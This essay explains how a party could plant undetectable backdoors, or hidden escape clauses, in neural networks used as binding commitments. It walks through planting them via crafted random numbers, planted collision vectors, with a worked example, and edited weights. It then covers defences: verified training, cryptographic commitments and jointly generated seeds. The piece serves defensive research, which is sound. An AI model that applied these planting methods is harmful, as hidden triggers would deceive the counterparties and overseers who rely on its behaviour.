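# Preventing hidden escape clauses in AI commitments through jointly controlled and verifiable training

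## Hidden escape clauses and the case for preventing them during training

A party can bind its future conduct by training a neural network to make certain decisions and then giving up the power to make them itself. Suppose two states share a river. Each agrees to let a trained network control its dam releases and gives the other a full copy of the network to examine before the agreement takes effect. The upstream network releases the agreed share for every river level, rainfall figure and season that the downstream engineers test. But the ministry that trained it has kept a secret number. When officials use it to adjust the last decimal places of the gauge readings, a change too small for anyone to notice, the network holds the water back.

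The network in this example is a *committed policy*, a trained neural network that a party hands over or publishes and that will decide the party's future actions. The hidden behaviour is an *escape clause*, because it lets the upstream state depart from what it promised. Machine-learning researchers call such behaviour a *backdoor*, and the input, or change to an input, that activates it a *trigger*. The upstream state is the *committer*, the party whose policy is being trained and who might plant a clause. The downstream state is the *counterparty*, which relies on the commitment. In a mutual agreement like this one, each state is both. The *verifier* checks the evidence about training, and could be the counterparty, an agreed third party or the public.

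Interest in such arrangements comes from game theory. Rational parties sometimes miss a deal that would benefit both because neither can credibly promise to keep it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes easing this problem with commitment devices built for AI agents, much as escrow payments and legal contracts ease it for people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that the agents themselves could be the devices, since they can act on conditions too complex to write into an ordinary contract. It also warns that the same power could be used for extortion and brinkmanship. For states, *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty.

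Moshe Tennenholtz introduced an older model of the idea, program equilibrium, in 2004. Players submit computer programs and read each other's source code before the game begins, so a program can, for example, cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this becomes difficult when nobody can fully inspect the code. The difficulty is acute for neural networks, because a counterparty can have all the weights (the numbers that fix the network's behaviour) and still not know what the network will do.

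Inspecting a network more closely may not reveal a hidden escape clause. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for certain kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* to a class of deep networks for which even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell the two apart. These proofs cover particular architectures, and a given clause in a given network may well be detectable, but a counterparty cannot count on that.

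### Where a backdoor can be neutralised

Someone might still be able to disable a backdoor that nobody can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider attempts to do so during training, after training, and at evaluation, when the network receives an input and returns a decision.

At evaluation, the counterparty can repeatedly add random noise to the input and average the results. In the river example, small random changes to the last decimals of the gauge readings would mask the ministry's secret number. The method depends on knowing how large a trigger can be. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it, and in the extreme case, enough noise to defeat the trigger would also ruin the network's ordinary decisions. A committer would normally know the amount of noise, since averaging changes the policy it promised and it would have to agree to the change.

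After training, the counterparty can train the network a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but this may not work. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that anyone can convert a network into an equivalent one of comparable size, with one extra layer, that further training by the standard method does not change at all. They leave open whether backdoors that are undetectable to a reader of the weights can be equally persistent. In the case of commitments, a separate objection is that a counterparty who gets to adjust the committer's policy could plant something of its own.

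The main alternative to prevention is to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this can work, and Vafa (2026) explains the method in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, using the example of a calculator that gets a few sums wrong. To find 595 + 1431, the user picks a random number *r*, computes (595 + *r*) + (1431 − *r*), repeats this with new values of *r* and takes the most common answer. This relies on the structure of addition, and the proofs for neural networks likewise require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as lying close to a linear function or a polynomial. Where the answers have no structure, a defender who can only query the network does no better than one who trains a new network from scratch. The decisions of a negotiating agent probably don't follow a simple enough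 pattern. A rule that allocates a fixed share of a river's flow might, but a rule that simple hardly needs a neural network.

The remaining option is to verify the training itself. If a verifier can confirm that the committer ran an agreed procedure on agreed data with honestly generated random numbers, nobody has to find or remove an escape clause afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines proof-of-training-data as any protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. Such a protocol would provide much of what a counterparty would want.

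Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues see two drawbacks in this approach. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. More seriously, the approach suits a trainer who supplies only computing power. When the trainer also supplies the expertise, and so chooses the architecture, data and settings, proof that the declared procedure was followed gives much less assurance, because the procedure itself may be harmful. A committer will nearly always supply that expertise. The counterparty therefore needs evidence that the declared training took place and, separately, some reason to think the declared procedure is harmless.

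### What determines a trained network

Training usually begins with random weights and improves them by *gradient descent*, which moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight *w* and should return 5 when the input is 1. If *w* starts at 2, the squared error is 9, and its slope with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−6) = 2.6. Another step gives 3.08.

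A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, here "after step 2, *w* = 3.08". Anyone who has the checkpoint, the next training example and the rule can work out that step 3 gives 3.464, and can object if the trainer reports something else. Large runs update billions of weights at each step, using a batch of many examples. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a single step as a function of the current weights, the state of the optimiser and the batch of data. The optimiser is the part of the program that computes the updates, and it may keep running averages of earlier slopes. The function returns new weights and a new optimiser state, and the next step starts from those.

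The finished network therefore depends on a fairly short list of inputs. A committer could bring a clause in through any of them.

- The architecture, meaning the layers and the connections between them. A committer could include a component that checks for a secret signature in the input and overrides the normal output when one is present.
- The data. Examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour can teach it to the network.
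- The randomness, which covers the initial weights, the order of the data and any noise or sampling along the way. A committer could substitute numbers that look random and are not.
- The update rule, meaning the measure of error, the optimiser and settings such as the step size. An extra term in the measure of error could reward the hidden behaviour.
- The code that carries out the rule. A few lines that overwrite some weights after the last step would be enough, however innocent the rule looks on paper.
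- The hardware. Different chips can round the same sum differently, so a verifier who repeats a calculation has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a committer can hide small deliberate changes among them. A tampered chip could do more.

If all six are fixed, so is the network. This requires keeping a record of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the trainer save the training code, the sequence of data batches and periodic snapshots of the weights. It calls even this a nontrivial technical challenge, especially when one network learns from the judgements of another that is also in training.

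*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a similar list of the ways a trigger condition can reach a model, including some that bypass training. An attacker can edit the weights directly, supply a secret along with the input, or have the model consult an outside service while it runs. Verified training protects against direct edits only if someone also confirms that the network installed at the dam is the one the training run produced. It doesn't protect against the use of an outside service, so the counterparty must also check the system around the network.

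### Pinning down a record without publishing it

The full record of a large training run would be enormous, and the committer may consider much of it secret. With cryptographic methods, the committer can prove things about the record, and make any later change to it detectable, without handing it over.

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string, a kind of fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. A *hash commitment* uses these properties to fix a choice without revealing it. Suppose Ana and Ben play rock-paper-scissors by letter. Ana writes "rock" followed by a long random string, hashes the whole thing and sends Ben the result. Ben replies "paper". Ana then reveals what she wrote, and Ben hashes it himself to confirm that she did not switch to "scissors" after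 reading his letter. Without the random string, Ben could have hashed all three words before replying and seen which one matched. A committer can fix a dataset or a set of initial weights in the same way before training starts. Others can later use the fingerprint to check that the dataset or weights did not change, but not whether the dataset contained poisoned examples from the start.

A *Merkle tree* extends this to many items. With four checkpoints, the committer hashes each one, then hashes the fingerprints of checkpoints 1 and 2 together, does the same for 3 and 4, and finally hashes the two results together. The final fingerprint, called the root, commits them to all four checkpoints. To show that checkpoint 3 was among them, the committer sends it along with the fingerprint of checkpoint 4 and the joint fingerprint of 1 and 2. The verifier then recomputes the root and checks that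 it matches the original. With a million checkpoints, the proof for one of them needs only about twenty fingerprints.

In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the trainer builds such a tree over a description of the run, the indices of the examples used, and the fingerprints of the data, then signs the root. Trees also help settle disputes when two parties run the same training and get different roots. The parties can follow the mismatched branches down to the step where their results first diverged, as in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

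A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and holds two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. Ana wants to convince him that they differ. Ben puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again, and asks Ana whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. If the balls were identical, Ana would be guessing, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. So if she answers correctly all twenty times, Ben has good reason to believe her, though he still does not know which ball is red.

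For training, the statement to be proved would be roughly that the committer knows data and random numbers that match certain published fingerprints, and that running the declared procedure on them produces exactly this network. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs of this kind could cover the largest training runs. Such a proof shows only that the committer carried out the declared computation, so a committer who declares poisoned data and trains on it faithfully can still produce a valid proof.

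### How the committer differs from the usual attacker

Most research on backdoors assumes that the attacker is tampering with somebody else's model. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a policy report, gives the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories that later entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The report's remedies include access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. These all assume that the developer wants a clean model, but a developer making a commitment about its own model may want a hidden escape clause, and it runs the logs.

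Work on proving how a model was trained has mostly assumed an attacker who wants to save money. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) sets the standard that forging a training record should cost at least as much as honest training. The attacker in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) has the final weights of a model that someone else trained and wants a valid record for less than the cost of training it. A committer, by contrast, owns the model and sees every intermediate state. If the clause is valuable enough, the committer will pay for an honest run, a dishonest run, and as many repetitions as it takes to make the dishonest run look like the honest one. A guarantee that cheating costs as much as training therefore gives little protection against a committer willing to pay for both.

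Liu and Sharma assume a trainer that is a closer match. It controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, but cannot break standard cryptography. They worry mainly about researchers who make false claims about their models' training data. Between rival states, even the checking software could be a target. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) list backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure among the risks of cooperation, although they judge verification to be one of the more suitable areas for it.

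A committer may also need to change very little. Someone who fakes a whole training run leaves many false steps that a verifier could find. But in the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, the dishonest run uses the same data and update procedure as the honest one, and differs only in how it generates the random numbers for the network's first layer.

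## Backdoors planted through the random numbers alone

Suppose the downstream engineers could check everything about the ministry's training run except where its random numbers came from. They approve the architecture, data, update rule, code and hardware, then repeat every step and get exactly the same weights. Two cryptographic results show that the network could still contain an escape clause. In both, the committer follows the agreed procedure and cheats only when generating numbers that should be random.

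### Features that all change sign together

Goldwasser and colleagues built their 2022 backdoor for *random Fourier features*, a method in which the trainer fills the first layer, which is most of the network, with random numbers and never changes them. Each unit in that layer has a list of random weights *g*, one for each number in the input *x*, and a random offset *b*. The unit multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the products (written *g*·*x*) and outputs the *feature* cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)). Training only sets how much each feature counts in a final sum. The network outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. With enough features, the sum can approximate quite complicated rules.

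An honest trainer draws every entry of *g* from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A dishonest trainer first picks a secret list of numbers *k*, as long as the input, and then draws each *g* from a subtly different distribution in which *g*·*k* almost always falls very close to a whole number plus a half. A cosine wave of this kind repeats whenever *g*·*x* + *b* grows by 1, so an extra half turns its value upside down. If *g*·*x* + *b* is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If *g*·*k* is 3.5, replacing *x* with *x* + *k* gives cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. The same happens to every feature at once. The final sum therefore changes sign, and so does the decision, whatever the network learned. (The proof assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero to begin with.)

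This is the kind of clause the upstream ministry wanted. The key *k* can consist mostly of zeros, so the ministry would need to adjust only a few readings. For an input of a million numbers, the theorem's formula allows a key that changes about a hundred of them.

The trainer carries out every step after the first layer honestly, running the ordinary training routine on the crafted features and the ordinary data. The backdoor works even if that routine was designed to make the network resist small changes to its inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could therefore specify the algorithm and the data exactly, demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used both, and still receive a backdoored network.

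### Why an inspector cannot tell

The backdoor is *white-box undetectable*. Suppose a coin toss decides whether training uses honest or crafted random numbers. An inspector who has the finished weights, the training data and a feasible amount of computing time can't guess the result noticeably better than chance. Publishing the random numbers after the run doesn't help, because in this network they are the first-layer weights, which the inspector already has.

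The proof shows that a successful inspector could be used to solve a problem from cryptography. The two networks differ only in the lists *g*, so anyone with such lists from an unknown source could run the training on them, show the result to the inspector, and learn from the answer whether the lists were drawn honestly. Telling these lists apart is a form of a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. In its basic version, the solver receives many random vectors, each with a number between 0 and 1, and must decide whether the numbers are pure noise or whether each is the fractional part of the vector's product with a secret direction, plus a small error. Cryptographers have shown that an efficient solution would also find unusually short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which they believe is hard even for quantum computers. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum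 computers relies on the same belief.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second version for a network of ReLU units, which output *g*·*x* when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network outputs yes when the average across units exceeds a threshold. The dishonest trainer draws the lists *g* with slightly more spread along one secret direction. Adding that direction to an input makes the products *g*·*x* vary more. Since the units discard negative products, this wider variation pushes the average over the threshold. This clause can turn a no into a yes but not the reverse. Finding the extra spread is the *sparse PCA* detection problem. Its difficulty rests on the conjecture that no efficient method can tell whether someone has hidden a modest group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

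These models are weak by current standards. They have a single hidden layer, and training never changes its random weights. In an ordinary deep network, training changes the weights at every step and might destroy a pattern planted in their initial values.

The lattice-based version has a further weakness, which Bogdanov and colleagues credit to the cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs more powerful than those the key provides. This probably doesn't help the counterparty. If no efficient test can distinguish the crafted network from an honest one, then an efficient attack on the crafted network must work about equally well on the honest one. The committer can use that attack too, so honest random numbers would not make this architecture a safe choice for a commitment.

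### A secret vector in the first layer

The network that Bogdanov and colleagues consider also starts with a frozen random layer, but any number of trained layers can follow it. Their backdoor keeps the output almost exactly the same when the input changes in a way that ought to matter, rather than flipping the output with a small change to the input.

The first layer is a table of numbers, or matrix, *A*, with *m* rows and *n* columns. It compresses an input of *n* numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. Random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs, which makes it a reasonable first step for a network. An honest trainer fills *A* with independent draws from the standard normal distribution. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector *z*, a random list of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, and then produces a matrix for which *Az* is almost zero.

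Here is how this works for a layer with four inputs and two outputs. Let *z* be (1, −1, 1, 1).

1. The committer draws a first row honestly and gets (0.8, −0.3, −1.1, 0.5). Its product with *z* is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 0.5.
2. To cancel this, the committer subtracts 0.5/4 = 0.125 times *z* from the row, which leaves (0.675, −0.175, −1.225, 0.375). The product with *z* is now 0.
3. The committer draws a second row, (−0.6, 1.2, 0.4, −0.2), whose product with *z* is −1.6. The same correction turns it into (−0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2), and that product is 0 as well.
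4. For the input *x* = (120, 45, 200, 90), the layer now outputs (−138.125, 190). For *x* + *z* = (121, 44, 201, 91), it outputs (−138.125, 190) again.

With the original rows, the two outputs would have differed by 0.5 and −1.6. With the corrected rows, the later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so no training of those layers could make their outputs differ between the two inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair of inputs a *collision*. The owner of *z* can produce one for any input by adding *z* to it.

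In the real construction, the committer leaves a tiny random remainder in each row, because an exact zero would almost never occur in an honestly generated matrix. The later layers must not magnify this remainder too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like pixel brightness values.

An inspector could find *z* in the small example by trying all sixteen patterns of plus and minus signs. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ patterns.

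### Why even unlimited computing power barely helps

An honest matrix with many more columns than rows also has secret vectors of this kind. There are so many sign patterns that a few nearly cancel by chance, leaving a remainder in each row of about 1/2^(*n*/*m*) of the usual size. No one knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest committer has one only because it chose the vector before the matrix.

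The procedure distorts the odds a little, because it is twice as likely to produce a matrix that nearly cancels twice as many sign patterns. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of nearly cancelled patterns hardly varies among honest matrices when *m* is much smaller than *n*, so the distortion stays small. They measure it by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures give to any event. This distance is of order √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. It limits how well any test can tell the two procedures apart, however much computing power the inspector has.

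If we ignore those factors and any constants, a layer that compresses its input ten-thousandfold has a distance of 0.01. An inspector with unlimited resources guessing whether such a network had a backdoor would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

Cryptographers usually require a much smaller advantage than this, and a simple test comes close to the limit. Cancelling *z* shortens every row slightly, so when the inspector adds up the squares of the matrix's entries, the total averages about *mn* − *m* instead of *mn*. The total also fluctuates randomly by about √(2*mn*), which is much larger than the difference in any single matrix. A counterparty that received many such networks from the same committer, each with a fresh matrix, could combine the evidence and start to see the difference after roughly *n*/*m* networks, but most commitments will involve only one.

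### How much power the secret gives

Bogdanov and colleagues define the *strength* of the backdoor as the smallest distance an efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs for two different inputs, divided by the largest distance the owner of *z* ever gets between the outputs for *x* and *x* + *z*. A strength above 1 means that the owner always gets outputs closer together than an efficient outsider can. Under the same lattice assumptions, the strength is of order 2^(*n*/*m*) before corrections.

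The corrections can be large. One is a factor of about √(*nm*). Another is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio between the most and the least that they can stretch a difference, which can multiply from layer to layer. The leaky ReLU, a common type of unit, shrinks negative values a hundredfold by default, so five layers of them could contribute a factor of ten billion, or about 2³³. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only when the first layer compresses heavily or the later layers are few and distort little.

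Bogdanov and colleagues also planted vectors in single layers with 100 inputs and searched for competing vectors. They report the length of *Az*; a smaller length means a closer collision.

| Outputs (*m*) | Planted vector | Best of three search methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

With ten outputs, the planted vector beats the best search by a factor of nearly 200 million. A standard test for normality found nothing unusual in any row of a backdoored matrix with 30 outputs. A fourth method, the lattice algorithm LLL, can recover *z* in small cases if the committer makes *Az* too close to zero. The team ran it with up to 50 inputs and expects rounding errors to make it fail with more.

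The statistical theorem does not cover these settings. For 100 inputs and 10 outputs, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.32, which would be a poor guarantee even without the missing factors. An honestly generated matrix of that size should contain sign patterns within about 0.01 of zero in each row, but none within 10⁻¹⁰. An inspector with unlimited time could try every pattern, find *z* and know that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and think it plausible that no efficient test would detect the planted pattern, but they have not proved it.

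They also trained a complete network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The frozen first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the network produces an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar pictures. A simple classifier using the embedding identifies the type of clothing about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Narrowing the range of pixel values to make room for a larger multiple of *z* lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. With the backdoor, an ankle boot and its altered version can be orders of magnitude closer in the embedding than two ordinary pictures of boots.

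This shows that a network of the required type can learn something and that the backdoor works in it, but not that the guarantees hold at this size. Here *n*/*m* is only about 3, so 2^(*n*/*m*) is about 8, while √(*nm*) is about 450. The team did not estimate the total variation distance for the networks it built.

The choice of an embedding as the output also matters, because the theorem covers only networks that don't compress their data after the first layer. A network that sorts pictures into ten types has to compress its data again at the end, and so does a policy that chooses among a handful of actions. The owner's collisions would still work in such a policy, but the proof would no longer limit what outsiders can do. Anyone can find two different situations in which a policy with few options does the same thing.

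### What a collision would let a committer do

A collision lets the committer change the situation without changing the policy's response, which is useful if the committer promised that the policy would react to that change. It doesn't let the committer choose what the policy does.

Suppose the dam network reads the levels of a thousand upstream reservoirs, in whole centimetres, and must release more water when the upstream state stores more. The ministry raises the reservoirs where *z* has a +1 and lowers those where it has a −1. If *Az* is almost zero, *A* times 50*z* is too, so the ministry can change the levels by half a metre as easily as by a centimetre, and the network will release the same amount of water as before. If the biggest reservoirs are among those that rose, the upstream state has kept water that it promised to share.

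This is a clumsy escape clause. Since *z* has no zero entries, the ministry must control or falsify every reading. The pattern of rises and falls is also random, so it will often be useless. The key in the random Fourier construction is much more convenient, because it reverses the decision by changing only a few readings. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger kinds of control that are equally undetectable, so a counterparty shouldn't assume that this is impossible.

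Using either clause could expose the committer. In both constructions, the owner activates the backdoor by adding the key to the true input. If the counterparty has its own record of the true readings, it can subtract them from the readings the network received and recover the key. In the collision case, the key would be strong evidence of cheating, since nobody knows how to find such a vector except by planting it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that trainers could use such a key openly to prove that a model is theirs. But the counterparty would get this evidence only after the committer had used the clause, and only if it had independent measurements.

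If the random numbers were generated honestly, the matrix and the network would still have collisions, but the committer would not know where they are. The counterparty therefore gains little from checking that the numbers look random. It needs to know that the committer could not choose them, for example because both parties generated them together with a coin-flipping protocol.

### Backdoors written into finished weights

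Other recent constructions edit the network after training. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary trained image classifier. They choose a secret direction in the data that passes between its layers and strengthen the network's response to it, layer by layer, so that this response produces the answer they want. They then add random noise to hide the edit and compute a small change to the input image that triggers the response.

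Unlike the random-number backdoors, this works on architectures that people use. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the chosen answer 99.6% of the time in a vision transformer, whose accuracy on normal images fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. But a ResNet-18, an older type of image network, lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy on the same photographs, which a counterparty might well notice. On German traffic signs, the trigger worked in only 61% to 75% of cases, depending on the network. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect detection).

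Choudhary and colleagues prove that finding the edit is as hard as sparse PCA. They show that an inspector cannot tell the backdoored network from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights, but they do not show this for the original itself. They argue that the noisy copy behaves like the original, so a fair detector would have to pass it as clean. In their tests, the noisy copy and the original gave the same answer on between 97.2% and almost 100% of images. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training does not naturally produce a network with added noise. That objection seems right for a commitment, because the counterparty is entitled to ask whether the weights came from the declared run, and weights with noise added afterwards did not.

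Eggen and colleagues' method uses structure that the network already has. A network that learns to distinguish two classes must represent the difference between them as a direction in its internal data. They find such a direction, amplify it in a layer near the output, and compute an input change that pushes the network along that direction from one class to the other. They report high success rates with little loss of accuracy in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the network. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can detect the backdoor in practice.

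A complete check of the training run would catch both kinds of edit, even if the committer had chosen all the random numbers, because the edited network would not match the one the run produces. Backdoors planted through the random numbers pass the same check because the planted pattern is already in the initial weights.

However, repeating the run would not remove the directions that Eggen and colleagues exploit. They argue that every trained network contains such directions and that an attacker only has to identify them. A committer could therefore look for input changes that exploit an honestly trained network without editing it, although without the amplification these changes would presumably be larger or less reliable. The counterparty has the same weights and can run the same search, so it is at least in a better position than if it faced a secret key.

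## Random numbers that no single party can choose

A trainer who controls only the random numbers can still plant a backdoor, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to take that control away. The verifier can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers, at least one of which must be honest, can generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol.

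A client who pays someone else to train a model can safely supply the random numbers, because it would gain nothing by tampering with its own model. In a commitment between two states, letting the other state supply them only moves the problem. If the downstream engineers choose the first-layer matrix of the upstream state's network, they can plant a secret vector in it. It is also difficult for the trainer to prove that it sampled the numbers correctly, because no one can tell from a finished list where the numbers came from. The trainer can at best prove that it computed the list from a shorter number, and someone still has to choose that number. The two states therefore need to generate it together.

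### Flipping a coin by telephone

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a hypothetical divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Neither trusts the other to report the toss honestly.

In Blum's protocol, Bob multiplies two large primes, keeps them secret and sends Alice the product *n*. Alice picks a number *x*, squares it and sends Bob the remainder on division by *n*. Several numbers give the same remainder, half of them of one type and half of another, and Bob guesses which type Alice picked. Alice then reveals *x*, and Bob wins if he guessed right. She can't switch to a number of the other type after hearing his guess, because anyone who knows a number of each type with the same remainder can work out the primes. With *n* = 21, for example, 2 and 5 are of different types and both give the remainder 4.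 Their difference and sum, 3 and 7, are the two primes.

Hash commitments now do the same job more simply. Here is how the two states could generate four random bits.

1. The upstream ministry picks 1011, adds a long random string, hashes the whole thing and sends the fingerprint.
2. The downstream engineers pick 0110 and send it openly.
3. The ministry reveals 1011 and the random string, and the engineers check them against the fingerprint.
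4. Both sides combine the two numbers with *exclusive-or* (XOR), writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is 1101.

For any number the ministry picked, each of the sixteen possible results corresponds to exactly one choice by the engineers. So if the engineers chose at random, the result is random, even if the ministry chose its number deliberately. The ministry has the same protection if it chose at random, because the engineers had to choose without knowing its number. A real *seed*, the short number from which all the others follow, would have about 256 bits.

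The ministry knows the result after step 2, so it can start training and put off step 3 until the end. Blum designed his protocol to let one party get a random number that it did not choose, use it in private and later prove what it was. This would suit a committer that wants to keep its weights secret during training.

### From a short seed to billions of weights

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that expands a seed into as many random-looking numbers as training needs. A simple one hashes the seed together with the number 1, then with 2, and so on, and uses the resulting fingerprints as random bits. A second program turns the bits into draws from the bell curve. Anyone who has the seed can repeat both steps and compare the output with the network's initial weights.

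The parties also have to agree on the generator, and governments have tampered with generators before. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) recounts how the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed a generator called Dual_EC into official standards in the 2000s. Researchers had voiced doubts by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its software libraries. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed that the NSA had a programme to weaken encryption standards. The flaw in Dual_EC let someone with secret information predict its later outputs. Prediction is harmless in a commitment, where everyone may know the seed anyway, but a generator would be dangerous if its numbers had a pattern that only its designer knew.

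Dahiya and colleagues also altered the default random number generator of NumPy, a popular Python library, to attack the noise-averaging defence that a counterparty might use when it runs a policy. That defence can certify how far an input must change before the decision could flip. In tests on 500 photographs, a crude alteration made the defence overstate this distance by up to 81 times, but standard tests of randomness exposed the alteration. With a subtler alteration, which modified only some of the numbers, the defence overstated the distance by at most 6 times, and by half or more for about 7% of the photographs. The subtler alteration passed a common test for normality, and the best tests in the suite published by NIST, the US standards agency, caught it reliably only in samples of more than 100,000 bits. NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for those tests.

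Parties who share a seed can each run their own copy of the generator and compare the outputs. Even a single altered bit will cause a mismatch, so they don't need statistical tests. The agreement must also cover the conversion to bell-curve numbers. NumPy uses 8 bits of each 64-bit number to select a slice of the curve, one for the sign and others for the position within the slice, so a small change to the conversion can distort the result even if the original bits were correct.

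The default generators in machine-learning software are poor choices for this purpose because their designers put speed first. PyTorch, for instance, uses one based on a deliberately weakened cipher. Dahiya and colleagues argue that stronger generators are too slow for many applications, but this shouldn't be a problem for initial weights, which the trainer draws only once. At one gigabyte per second, generating a trillion four-byte weights would take a little over an hour on a single machine.

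### Why a planted vector no longer works

To plant a vector, a committer chooses it first and then builds a matrix that nearly cancels it. With a joint seed, the coin flip determines the matrix first, and the committer would then have to find a vector that fits it.

Bogdanov and colleagues state an assumption under which this is infeasible. Given a random matrix that compresses its input, no efficient method has more than a negligible chance of finding a list of moderately sized whole numbers, not all zero, that nearly cancels every row. The assumption holds if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The best efficient method they cite leaves a remainder in each row of about √(*m*/*n*) of the usual size, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* the number of outputs. For a layer that compresses its input a hundredfold, that remainder is about a tenth of the usual size, while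 a planted vector could leave about 10⁻³⁰.

The committer can keep searching after training ends, so the assumption has to hold for as long as the policy is in force, which might need to be decades for an agreement about dams. Blum put a five-year limit on disputes under his protocol, partly because he did not expect anyone to keep the factors of a 160-digit number hidden for longer.

The argument also assumes that the generator's output has no exploitable pattern even for someone who knows the seed, as the committer does. This is stronger than the usual guarantee, which is that the output looks random to someone who doesn't know the seed. Cryptographers often make the stronger assumption about good hash functions, and NIST's new standard for quantum-resistant encryption relies on it when it expands a public matrix from a short seed.

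If the generator is good, even a committer that picks the seed alone would struggle to plant a vector, because it would have to find a seed that happened to produce a suitable matrix. But it could try millions of seeds and keep the one that produced the network it liked best. The coin flip is meant to prevent this selection, and most of its weaknesses let a party regain some of that choice.

### When one side walks away

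After step 2 of the coin flip, the ministry knows the result and the engineers don't. If the ministry dislikes the result, it can claim that its computer failed and never reveal its number. Suppose the two sides are tossing a single coin, and the engineers respond to such failures by tossing their own coin. The ministry then gets the result it wants three times out of four, half the time from the first toss and half of the remaining time from the second.

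*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that no two-party protocol can remove this advantage completely. If a protocol has *r* rounds of messages and honest parties always agree on the result, one party can shift the odds by at least 1/(8*r* + 2) by quitting at the right moment. The proof considers what each side would announce if the other stopped responding. These fallback results are independent before the first message and identical after the last. Somewhere in between, one side must learn something useful before the other, which it can use to decide whether to quit now or one message later. Cleve also describes a protocol that tosses many coins in turn and takes the majority, so that quitting spoils only one of them. The possible bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*r*.

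The theorem assumes that the honest side has to announce a result whatever happens. A counterparty can often refuse to announce one, since without a seed there is no training run to rely on. Blum proposed a judge who could use the signed messages to force a reluctant party to finish. Rival states have no such judge, and a deadline may make refusal harmful, so they would need another remedy.

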